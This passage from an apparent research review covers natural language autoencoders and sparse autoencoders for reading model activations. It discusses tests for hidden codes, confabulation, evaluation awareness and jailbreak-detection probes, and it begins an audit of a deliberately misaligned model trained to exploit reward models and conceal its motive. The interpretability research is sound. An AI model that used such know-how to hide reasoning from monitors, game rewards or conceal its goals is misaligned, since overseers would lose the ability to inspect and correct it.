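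One text described a political purge in Korea in 1519 and broke off partway through the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". According to Claude's summary, the title needed completing, the story was moving on to a cabinet meeting the next day, and the text was written in the style of a formal chronicle.

After the warm start, FVE was usually around 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6 to 0.8 in the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated. The gains were roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps would help about as much as going from 2,000 to 4,000.

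The explanations also became more informative on tests with known answers, although some gains were small. For Opus 4.6, accuracy on a set of classification questions rose from 83% to 86%. The writing got worse, which is unsurprising because the reward depends only on reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on two of their tests peaked early and then fell while reconstruction kept improving. One tested whether the explanation named a plausible method for solving a maths problem, and the other whether it revealed when a book was written.

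The warm start adds assumptions that are not in the loss. Claude writes its summaries from the text, without seeing the activation, so they describe what Claude predicts a language model would represent. They might include things the target does not represent and omit things it does. The summaries' layout of short paragraphs with topic headings persists throughout later training, so some of Claude's assumptions about what to mention may persist as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, which they tried to limit by using mostly ordinary text instead of conversations, where Claude might second-guess the behaviour of an AI assistant.

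### Editing a planned rhyme

An explanation can also be used to steer the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues demonstrated this with a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally completes it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Earlier research found that, at the end of the first line, Claude Haiku 3.5 already represented "rabbit" as a possible final word for the second.

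The NLA for Opus 4.6 gave a similar picture. At the line break, its explanation mentioned a rabbit again and again and suggested several endings with that word. (It also quoted lines that were not in the prompt, a common fault in these explanations.)

To test whether this plan affected the output, the researchers edited the explanation. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and subtracted one result from the other:

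Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

They then added a vector in this direction to the target's activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the length of the added vector relative to the activation. Adding the difference, instead of inserting the edited reconstruction directly, cancels errors that both reconstructions share and preserves the parts of the target's original activation that the explanation does not describe.

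With α at 0.5 or more, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", in roughly equal numbers. One output was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at about half, because some outputs were odd or broke off into comments about the poem. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. In Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse", so the choice of layer may explain some of the failures.

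The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a direction that affects the target. It is weaker evidence that the model swapped one planned rhyme for another. "Mouse" does not rhyme with "grab it", so the edit may just have made words such as "mouse" and "house" more likely. The verbalizer's role is also unclear, since the steering direction comes entirely from the reconstructor. A useful control would replace the explanation with a short handwritten text about a rabbit, change it to one about a mouse, and test whether the resulting direction works equally well.

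A second experiment avoided putting the desired answer into the explanation. A line of code in the system prompt rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers took explanations at the end of the code, changed "reward" to "penalty", and steered with the average difference over five explanations. This made the model give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did, and it still always answered with a number.

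The edit did not mention an answer, so this result is harder to explain as the edit promoting particular words. But a random direction is a weak control, since a direction related to penalties might make the model follow the user's request more closely for other reasons. Changing the explanation so that *odd* numbers incur a penalty would be a better test. Small changes to the prompt also affected whether Opus 4.6 gave even numbers in the first place, and the behaviour did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

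Researchers can also do arithmetic on activations and then have the autoencoder describe the result in text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combined activations to form analogies such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The explanations usually named the target of the analogy and seldom mentioned the subtracted word.

### Testing for hidden codes

The verbalizer and reconstructor are trained together, so they could develop a code that people can't read. For example, the order of five paragraphs could convey almost 7 bits, since there are 120 orders. Each choice between two equally suitable synonyms could convey another bit. The explanation would still look normal, but much of the information would be in its form rather than its meaning.

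Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the wording or order of explanations contained a code by altering the explanations before giving them to the reconstructor. The changes should destroy any such code and lower FVE. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points and translating it into French each caused only a small drop in FVE, and the drop did not grow during training.

Two other changes lowered FVE considerably: rewriting the explanation to make it coherent, and shortening it to two or three sentences. The gap may have widened later in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not regard these results as clear signs of a hidden code, because both changes remove content. The coherent version, for example, leaves out contradictory claims. Even so, the lower FVE suggests that the reconstructor benefits from material that a reader would probably dismiss as confused. Several conflicting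 guesses might contain more information about an activation than any one of them.

Denamganaï independently tested one of the released NLAs by having a language model that took no part in the training paraphrase the explanations. The resulting loss was only 2.1% of the distance to the explanation of a different activation. This is also evidence against a code that depends on exact wording.

None of these tests would detect a code that depends on which things the explanation mentions. Suppose the verbalizer mentioned a white jacket whenever the input text was informal, and the reconstructor learned the connection. Paraphrasing the explanation, shuffling it or translating it into French would preserve the mention of a white jacket, so FVE would stay high, but a reader would form a false belief about the input text. The tests make codes based on style or order unlikely, but they do not show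 that the reconstruction depends on what each statement would mean to a person.

### Copying the input

The verbalizer could also get a good score by copying the target's input. The reconstructor is derived from the target, so it would produce a similar activation given the same text. The explanation would then be accurate and readable but would add nothing to the text the researcher already has.

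Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations sometimes quote the input but do not consist mostly of quotations. They argue that explanations cannot copy the whole input because they have fewer than 500 tokens, while the training texts are longer. But an activation may depend mainly on the most recent words, in which case a short quotation would be enough to reconstruct it.

Bazzani and Mossing's results suggest that this is a serious possibility. They trained one NLA whose verbalizer received the activations for 12 consecutive tokens and whose reconstructor had to rebuild the last of those activations. Its explanations contained, on average, a run of 11.2 tokens copied exactly from the text, compared with 2.8 for their standard NLA. They then trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text instead of an explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8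 for the NLA.

A dozen words of the input thus achieved most of what the NLA's explanations did by this measure. This shows that an FVE of 0.6 can be easy to reach, but not that the standard NLA relies on copying, since it quotes far less. The same baseline would be useful for the Claude models.

### The cost of training and reading

Reinforcement learning for the open model Gemma-3-27B raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. It took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each, or 576 GPU-hours, not counting the warm start. For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues trained an activation oracle for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B in 90 hours on the somewhat newer H200.

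Much of the compute goes into generating explanations. Bazzani and Mossing trained for 500 steps with 256 activations per step, generating eight explanations for each activation, or about a million in total. They limited each explanation to 150 tokens.

A trained NLA sometimes works on several versions of a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good results from reusing NLAs after training the target model further, though they did not study this carefully. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* also reports that NLAs worked on lightly modified versions of their targets, and that reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model.

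Reading activations with an NLA still takes a lot of compute after training. An NLA for a Claude model writes about 500 tokens per activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer conversations in full, and they usually examine selected passages. An SAE needs only one pass through a small network for each activation.

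Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the number of explanation tokens by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and explaining the average. With groups of 64 tokens and a limit of 150 tokens per explanation, explaining the same conversation would take about 23,000 tokens. Averaging works for information that persists across a passage but can hide information present at only one token. They therefore trained an NLA on both single activations and averages of up to 256 activations, which made it better at detecting some brief signals in averages over many tokens.

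They also gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, but still had the reconstructor rebuild only one of them. This made the explanations more sensitive to information from early layers. The reward did not directly encourage the verbalizer to report information irrelevant to the layer being rebuilt.

### How many bits a text can carry

An explanation is a long code by the standards of description length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, each word can carry at most log₂ 100,000 bits, or about 16.6. Five hundred of them can carry

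500 × 16.6 ≈ 8,300 bits

The SAE code for a GPT-2 activation took 1,405 bits, although the two figures are for different models and different reconstruction quality.

Readable text carries far less information than the maximum because most sequences of words make no sense. If a language model could predict the words well enough to encode each one in 3 bits on average, the explanation would take about 1,500 bits. The loss does not reward the verbalizer for using fewer bits. A verbalizer that could use any sequence of words could convey the same information in a much shorter text, but the warm start and KL penalty discourage this because the designers wanted the text to be readable.

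The number of bits also limits what the text can convey about an activation. If an activation had d dimensions that followed independent bell curves with equal variance, reaching a given FVE would take at least

(d/2) log₂ (1/(1 − FVE)) bits

For Qwen3-8B's 4,096 dimensions and an FVE of 0.8, this comes to about 4,800 bits. But Bazzani and Mossing's explanations have at most 150 tokens from a vocabulary of about 152,000, so they could carry at most about 2,600 bits.

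They could reach that FVE only because real activations do not vary equally and independently in every dimension. An explanation that captures the few directions with the most variance can score well while leaving out many others. If the target stores a property in a direction where activations vary little, the verbalizer can omit that property with almost no reduction in FVE.

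## What successful reconstruction from text shows

An explanation can contain false statements and still allow a good reconstruction. What a high FVE tells us depends on which of these properties we want an explanation to have:

- It is *sufficient* if it contains enough information to pick out the activation.
- It is *supported* if its claims about the text the target model read are true.
- It is *faithful* if its claims about what the network represents or does are true.

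Suppose a model is given the text "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The claim "the text mentions Houston" is false, but it might help the reconstructor because both cities are in Texas. The claim "the text mentions Dallas" is true, but it doesn't show that the model used the city. The claim "the model has worked out that the state is Texas and is using this to find the capital" is about the model's computation, so a reader can't tell from the text whether it is true.

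NLA training directly rewards only sufficiency. Whether it also produces supported or faithful explanations has to be tested separately.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction does not test faithfulness. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The reconstruction score measures only how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.
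2. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs only a text that picks it out.
3. A text can pick something out without describing what it does, or while describing this wrongly.
4. An explanation is faithful only if the role it gives an activation is the role that the activation plays in producing the output.
5. An explanation can therefore score well without being faithful.

An activation might be associated with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and its explanation might mention these words and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the words alone were enough for the reconstructor, then deleting the part about bad news would leave the score unchanged. Replacing that part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed vector.

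An intervention could distinguish these explanations. In earlier research on Claude Haiku 3.5, researchers replaced the model's internal feature for Texas with one for California during the question about Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If Texas had played no part in the computation, the answer should not have changed in this way.

The argument shows that a false explanation can score highly, but not how often this happens. If true explanations usually produced closer reconstructions than false ones, a high score would still be some evidence that an explanation is true.

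Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a weak relationship between whether a claim is true and how much it helps reconstruction. They deleted individual claims about the input text from explanations and measured the increase in reconstruction error. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, so the researchers regard the reconstructor as only a weak check on any single claim.

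Šekrst and Geld reply that we should expect this order if the score tracks closeness to the text rather than truth, since true claims about a text are usually the closest to it. The test also covered only claims about the text, so it provides no evidence about claims such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news".

The steering experiments come closer to testing faithfulness. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation produced a steering direction that changed which numbers Claude Opus 4.6 chose. Šekrst and Geld accept that the word identified a state that affects the output. They point out that steering would have the same effect whether this state was a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain answers.

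They raise the same objection about evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic and found that explanations then mentioned testing less often. A state that represented only how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same pattern. Varying how artificial a prompt looks separately from the evidence that it is a test would help distinguish such a state from evaluation awareness.

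Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating explanations as hypotheses and confirming them by other methods. This works when researchers can inspect training data or trace a computation, but confirming a hidden goal is much harder because nobody has an independent record of the model's goals. Anthropic's summary for general readers nevertheless describes activations as encoding Claude's thoughts. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who reads this could treat an explanation as testimony, or the absence of an incriminating one as proof of innocence.

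### True accounts against false rivals

Denamganaï tested how well reconstruction separates true accounts from false ones, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 real conversations with a chatbot. The verbalizer's explanation of each conversation served as the true account. Denamganaï ran it and the alternative accounts through the reconstructor, then ranked them by the cosine similarity between each reconstructed activation and the real one.

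The first set of comparisons matched each true explanation against eight explanations of other conversations. The true explanation won all 320 comparisons, so the explanations were sufficient to pick out their activations.

The other rivals were edited copies of the true account. A language model not used in the NLA's training changed one, two or four claims and kept 96% to 98% of the wording. In one case it changed only "trademark" to "copyright". Denamganaï used only the edits that a language-model judge confirmed had changed the meaning.

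The true account beat these rivals in only 56% to 64% of comparisons, depending on the number of changed claims. Guessing would give 50%. With one changed claim, the figure was 60% across 35 conversations, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, so it is compatible with chance. There may still be a weak preference for the true account. When the rivals were instead made by six kinds of mechanical word swap, which did not necessarily make any claim false, the true account won 48% to 51% of comparisons.

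The geometry explains why a false claim costs so little. The reconstruction already misses the real activation by about 22°. Changing one token moves the reconstruction by 1.6°, nearly at right angles to the existing error. If the angle were exactly right, the new error θ would satisfy

cos θ = cos 22° × cos 1.6°

This increases the error by only about 0.06°, the same as Denamganaï measured for rival accounts with one false claim. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78°, about 30 times as much. Rewording a true account therefore affected the reconstructor more than making one claim false with almost no change in wording.

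The comparison favored the NLA in one respect, because the ranking used the real activation, which someone reading the explanation never sees. Every changed claim was about the conversation, and claims about what the model plans or intends might be easier or harder to separate.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports a larger audit, also using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time and counted a claim as grounded if the change lowered the reconstruction score by more than a set threshold. The explanations scored 0.84 on average, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, and 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02.

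This is a lower bound, because in a control with a topic known to be in the activation, the method detected the topic only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true figure would be about 7.5%, which is still small. "Grounded" means that the reconstruction depends on a claim, whether or not the claim is true.

The activation may not contain the specific facts. After correcting for chance, probes recovered them with about 6% accuracy, compared with about 18% for the general topic. If so, a verbalizer trained to write detailed descriptions would have to guess the details.

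### How often explanations confabulate

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured confabulation by running the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the claims it could check against the text and judged each one. False claims were common. In their NLAs for three Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that 64% of claims about themes were supported, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Even false claims were usually related to the text. For example, one explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention.

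Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims in the final explanation were more likely to be true if they had also appeared in earlier explanations. But this repetition is not independent confirmation, because neighbouring activations are often similar and could lead the same verbalizer to the same wrong guess.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia et al., 2026) found high rates of confabulation in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, classified 93% of the claims in the explanations for Qwen2.5-7B as unsupported or contradicted, compared with 83% for Gemma-3-12B and 76% for both Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. In NLAs that the researchers trained themselves for three open models, confabulation increased as reconstruction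 improved.

The two sets of figures are not directly comparable:

- Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported themes, entities and details separately, while Lek and colleagues pooled all claims. By Anthropic's figures, a pooled rate of false claims could be anywhere from 36%, if all the claims were about themes, to 76%, if all were about details.
- The Claude results came from text like that used to train language models. Lek and colleagues used the source texts of 12 classification tasks, such as identifying a topic or sentiment.
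- The judges were different language models, and so were the targets, which were Claude models in one case and smaller open models in the other.

Both studies left out claims about the model's hidden processing, so neither measured faithfulness.

The disagreement about training is harder to explain. Zhang and Turner also found that confabulation increased for Qwen2.5-7B. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 21% of claims to be supported after the warm start and 7.6% at the end of training. Larger verbalizers may be better at guessing details, or the difference may come from the texts and judges. Using the same judge for both groups of NLAs would help distinguish these explanations.

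Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and a "confabulation index". The index averages the rate of unsupported claims with the number of writing defects, such as unfinished sentences and contradictions, so the correlations partly reflect writing quality. They also measured unsupported claims separately and found that the rate rose by up to 11 percentage points.

The high rates also affect how we should read Denamganaï's experiment, which assumed that the verbalizer's explanation was true. If most of the explanation's claims were false, many edits replaced one false claim with another. We would then have no reason to expect either account to win more often, so a result near 50% would be weaker evidence of how the reconstructor responds to truth.

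### Useful information in false claims

Explanations with many false claims can still be informative. Lek and colleagues gave a language model only the explanations from the four released NLAs and asked it questions about the source texts. It answered 79% to 86% of the classification questions correctly and picked the true continuation of a text from ten options 97% to 99% of the time.

One of their examples suggests how this is possible. The source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the explanation named Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but they indicate that the text is about someone's real name, and two of the surnames resemble the right one. A reconstructor could use this information, even though a reader who believed any of the names would be misled.

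A stricter test used pairs of similar texts with different answers to the same question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The judge answered each question once with the right explanation and once with the explanation of the other text. The measure was the log of the ratio between the probabilities it gave to the correct answer. This rose from 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 nats within the first few hundred training steps. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

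Most of the increase occurred because the other text's explanation misled the judge more. The gain from having the right explanation rather than none rose from 0.19–0.29 nats to 0.31–0.49. The judge was at 50% without an explanation, so the typical probability it gave to the correct answer with the right one rose from 60–67% to 68–82%. Training made explanations more specific to their texts, but the headline measure overstates the benefit to someone reading the right explanation.

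### False descriptions in the warm start

If reconstruction required true claims, training should correct a verbalizer that began with false ones. Zhang and Turner tested this by changing the descriptions that Claude writes for the warm start. They used Anthropic's released code to train NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000.

In the mildest version, every description ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add it to every explanation, but fewer than 100 steps of reinforcement learning removed it completely. A fixed sentence gives no information about the activation and uses some of the 150 available tokens. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its descriptions. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of explanations mentioned the city.

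The result was very different when they asked Claude to write descriptions that were related to the text but false.

| | Ordinary descriptions | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Supported claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Supported claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same FVE, although one made about 11 times as many supported claims as the other. This is the clearest evidence that FVE can't be used to judge whether claims are true. Reinforcement learning removed material that didn't help reconstruction, but it had little effect on false material that did help. The KL penalty may also have helped preserve the false style.

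One of Zhang and Turner's two explanations for the high FVE is that a few true statements account for most of it. Even when Claude was supposed to write only false statements, it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA they trained on only the last paragraph of Claude's descriptions, which covers the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. This fits Bazzani and Mossing's finding that the last 12 tokens of the text were enough for a fairly good reconstruction.

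The other explanation is that the false statements varied systematically with the text. For example, when a passage described an exercise routine, the NLA with the false warm start described a book about exercise. The reconstructor could learn that such a book stands for an exercise routine. A reader looking only for themes would also learn something from that description, so the advice to read for themes is sounder than one might infer from the 0.7% figure.

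The experiment used one fairly small model and a small dataset. Larger models might recover more fully from a false warm start.

### Knowledge that comes from the verbalizer

A supported claim can also mislead if it comes from the verbalizer's own knowledge, since the verbalizer is itself a language model. If an activation represents Dallas, the verbalizer could infer that Dallas is in Texas and write "Texas". The claim would be true and would probably help the reconstructor, but the target model might never have made that inference.

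Lek and colleagues cite *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that verbalizations can reflect the verbalizer's own knowledge. Privileged information is information that only the target's activations could provide. Testing for it requires cases where the verbalizer could not have made the same claim from what it already knew.

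NLAs make such cases hard to find, because the verbalizer usually starts as a copy of the target and so contains nearly the same knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this problem with an NLA they built to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. The NLA's training data did not include the documents that had shaped the model, but its initial weights came from that model and contained implicit knowledge of them. The researchers also think a verbalizer could infer things that the activation does not encode.

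They argue that a single activation gives the verbalizer less material for such inferences than the whole text would. This limits the problem but doesn't remove it, since the verbalizer could infer "Texas" from the word "Dallas" alone. A useful control would be to teach the target model new facts after copying it to make the verbalizer. If the explanations then mentioned those facts, the verbalizer could not have drawn them from its earlier knowledge.

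### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues identify a limitation that would remain even with a perfect reconstructor. An ordinary NLA uses point reconstruction, meaning that the reconstructor has to predict one vector. Let μ be the average of the activations that could have led to a given explanation. If activations and predictions all have length 1, the lowest possible average error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

An explanation can therefore narrow down the possible activations without improving the score, as long as their average stays the same.

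In their example, the activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The average is (0, 0), so the lowest possible error is 2. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but right and left also average to (0, 0), so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer gets no reward for this information.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, uses a diffusion model as the reconstructor. It receives a noisy copy of the activation together with the explanation, and has to remove the noise. Suppose the true activation points right and the noisy copy is (0.55, 0.5), where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 in each coordinate. This point is almost as close to "up" as to "right":

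| | Without the explanation | With "horizontal" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of right | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| Probability of up | 0.44 | 0 |
| Best estimate | (0.48, 0.41) | (0.91, 0) |
| Squared error | 0.44 | 0.008 |

The explanation now helps a great deal, because it rules out a direction that the noisy copy had left open.

The reward adds up the denoising errors over many noise levels. If a and b are the amounts of activation and noise in the mixture, the noise level is λ = log(a²/b²), and the reward is

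−½ ∫ (average of ‖ε − ε̂‖²) dλ

Here ε is the noise and ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of it. λ ranges from −8 (almost pure noise) to 8 (almost the clean activation). With ideal denoising, an explanation increases this reward on average by almost exactly the amount of information it provides about the activation. Narrowing four equally likely directions to two provides one bit, or log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, so "horizontal" raises the reward by about 0.69 instead of zero.

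Real activations rarely come in exactly opposite pairs, and most information about them will probably shift the average at least slightly. The example shows that point reconstruction can miss useful information, but not how much it misses in practice.

Lek and colleagues trained both kinds of NLA on three open models. The table gives the share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

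| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Point reconstruction | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA explanations also had fewer writing defects, 0.75 to 0.99 per explanation compared with 1.38 to 1.63. They were about as useful for the classification questions, with differences of less than one percentage point. In predicting whether the target would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification, Flow-NLA scored 2.4 points higher for Gemma, but 2 points lower for Qwen and 4 points lower for Apertus.

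Most claims were still unsupported. Flow-NLA mainly prevented the increase in confabulation that point reconstruction caused during training, but did not remove the confabulation already present after the warm start. Its reward still depends only on the activation, so a false claim can earn a reward if it helps with denoising. The comparison also does not fully isolate the effect of the reward, because Flow-NLA scored explanations with a running average of recent reconstructors, while the ordinary NLA used the current one. Lek and colleagues mention other differences in how they ran the models.

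Rewarding explanations for agreeing with the source text would target confabulation more directly, and Bazzani and Mossing have tried a factuality reward. Lek and colleagues warn that supervision from the text would make explanations less faithful to what the activation alone reveals. A verbalizer might learn to describe what texts of this kind usually contain, even if the target model had not represented it.

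### Training the target model to be readable

The methods described so far leave the target model unchanged. Dingeto argues for changing the target model too, partly because of experiments with small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace descriptions. These texts came from templates, so Dingeto knew exactly which claims were true.

In all five runs of ordinary NLA training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. To detect them, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately. The share of claims that affected the reconstruction then fell from 53–89% to 8–23% in the parts of the text that carried codes, while true claims kept their effect.

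Codes of this kind would pass the paraphrasing and translation tests. But they appeared in very simple artificial settings, and Dingeto attributes the failures of the released Qwen NLA to facts missing from the activation rather than to codes.

Two other remedies failed. Rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims led it to merge and restructure its sentences, which raised the reward without grounding more of its claims. Training the target's activations to resemble their own reconstructions destroyed information that probes could previously read.

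The method that worked, RECAP, adds linear classifiers to the target model during training. The researcher chooses some content in advance, such as whether certain words occur in the text, and the classifiers have to predict it from the activation:

loss = language-modelling loss + w × classification loss

The second term has weight w. Because the target model trains together with the classifiers, it learns to keep the chosen content in a form that a linear probe can decode. Dingeto tested this with new probes, in case the model had encoded the content in a way that only the original classifiers could decode.

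In the artificial settings, new probes recovered the chosen content perfectly, and new NLAs produced correct descriptions of it almost every time, with no sign of private codes. The tradeoff was an increase of 0.001 nats in the language-modelling loss.

The results were less complete for the pretrained model Pythia-160M. With 64 chosen words, RECAP raised the AUC of new probes from 0.77–0.80 to 0.97–0.99 and increased the loss by about 0.01 nats. But even though probes could easily read the chosen content, a new verbalizer stated it correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, up from nearly 0% without RECAP.

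With 512 chosen words, the simplest version of the method failed because the classifiers could get a low loss by predicting that every word was absent. Giving equal weight to present and absent words fixed this, but the loss then rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats.

Dingeto also tested an adversary that edited explanations to raise the reconstruction score while keeping a lie in them. The edits removed about 87% of the penalty for lying. A probe on the RECAP model still separated true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 on a model without RECAP. The protection against lies therefore came from the probe, which read the activation directly, not from the reconstruction score.

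This approach gives up one of the main attractions of NLAs. A researcher has to decide beforehand what content matters, and training then puts it in a linear form, so the researcher has built the structure into the network. As with any probe, success also doesn't show that the network uses the content in that form. Dingeto tests whether claims are true and whether the reconstruction depends on them, but doesn't test the model's later computation.

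## Results on practical tasks

Someone who wants to detect harmful requests, steer a chatbot or find out why a model misbehaves cares whether a method works better or takes fewer resources than obvious alternatives, such as a linear probe, a well-written prompt or a careful reading of the transcript. They may not care whether the model's activations are really sparse sums of directions.

### SAEs against ordinary probes

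Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAEs with other ways of building probes. They had good reason to expect SAEs to help when data is scarce or unreliable. A probe on raw activations fits a weight for each of thousands of coordinates, so with few examples it can easily pick up accidental patterns. If a handful of latents already match concepts, a probe on those latents has far fewer weights to fit.

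The study used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, it took Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text, found the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder latents whose average values differed most between the two answers, and fitted a logistic regression to those latents. It compared this approach with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

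With many SAEs to choose from, one will beat the other methods on the test data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to the five other methods improves results. For each task, they selected the method that scored best on validation data and then evaluated it on the test data. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

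SAE probes brought no average gain with as few as two training examples, or when 95% of the examples had the same label. Logistic regression on raw activations did better on average than SAE probes when some training labels were wrong, and on eight tasks where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts.

The labels on latents were somewhat useful. In one of the eight tasks, a probe trained on English sentences had to detect the phrase "living room" in another language. The probe used a latent for living rooms, but also one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. When a language model ranked eight latents by relevance and the researchers kept only the top one, the AUC on the test sentences rose by 0.024.

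Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result on a safety task. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Linear probes on raw activations were nearly perfect, and probes on SAE features did worse. Because of this and other work, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

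An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so it can rearrange or lose information but can't add any. The same limit applied to GLPs. Their best meta-neurons beat single SAE latents, but when a probe could use every unit, the meta-neurons only matched raw activations. A linear probe is therefore hard to beat when a researcher has labelled examples. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the 113-task study, adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is for such tasks.

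### Steering and detecting concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compares SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and several supervised methods for finding a concept's direction. It uses 500 concepts, taken from the labels of existing SAE latents, at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept, half of them responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept.

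The simplest supervised method, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. The resulting vector can both steer the model and detect the concept.

In the steering test, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any one of them is zero. A response that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores zero. The detection test included texts that used a related word in a different sense.

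Prompting was the best way to steer, followed by fine-tuning. Difference-in-means was among the best detectors and beat SAEs at both detection and steering. Wu and colleagues also introduced a method that trains a single direction for both tasks and was competitive at each.

The supervised methods had examples of each concept, while the SAEs had only their existing labels. Those labels describe the texts that activate a latent, which may differ from what the model writes when someone turns the latent up. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal on these grounds. When they used supervision to select and label the latents, SAEs came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. They also found evidence that a low L0 may not be crucial for steering.

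SAE dictionaries therefore contain better steering directions than AxBench suggested, and much of the difficulty is finding them. But a researcher with the labelled data to find them could also compute a difference in means without training an SAE.

### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Auditing suits unsupervised methods better, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for and so can't collect labelled examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had deliberately misaligned. The model had learned to exploit errors in reward models, which score answers during training in place of human raters.

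The model was trained in two stages. The first used invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from liking chocolate in recipes to disliking advice to see a doctor. The second stage trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

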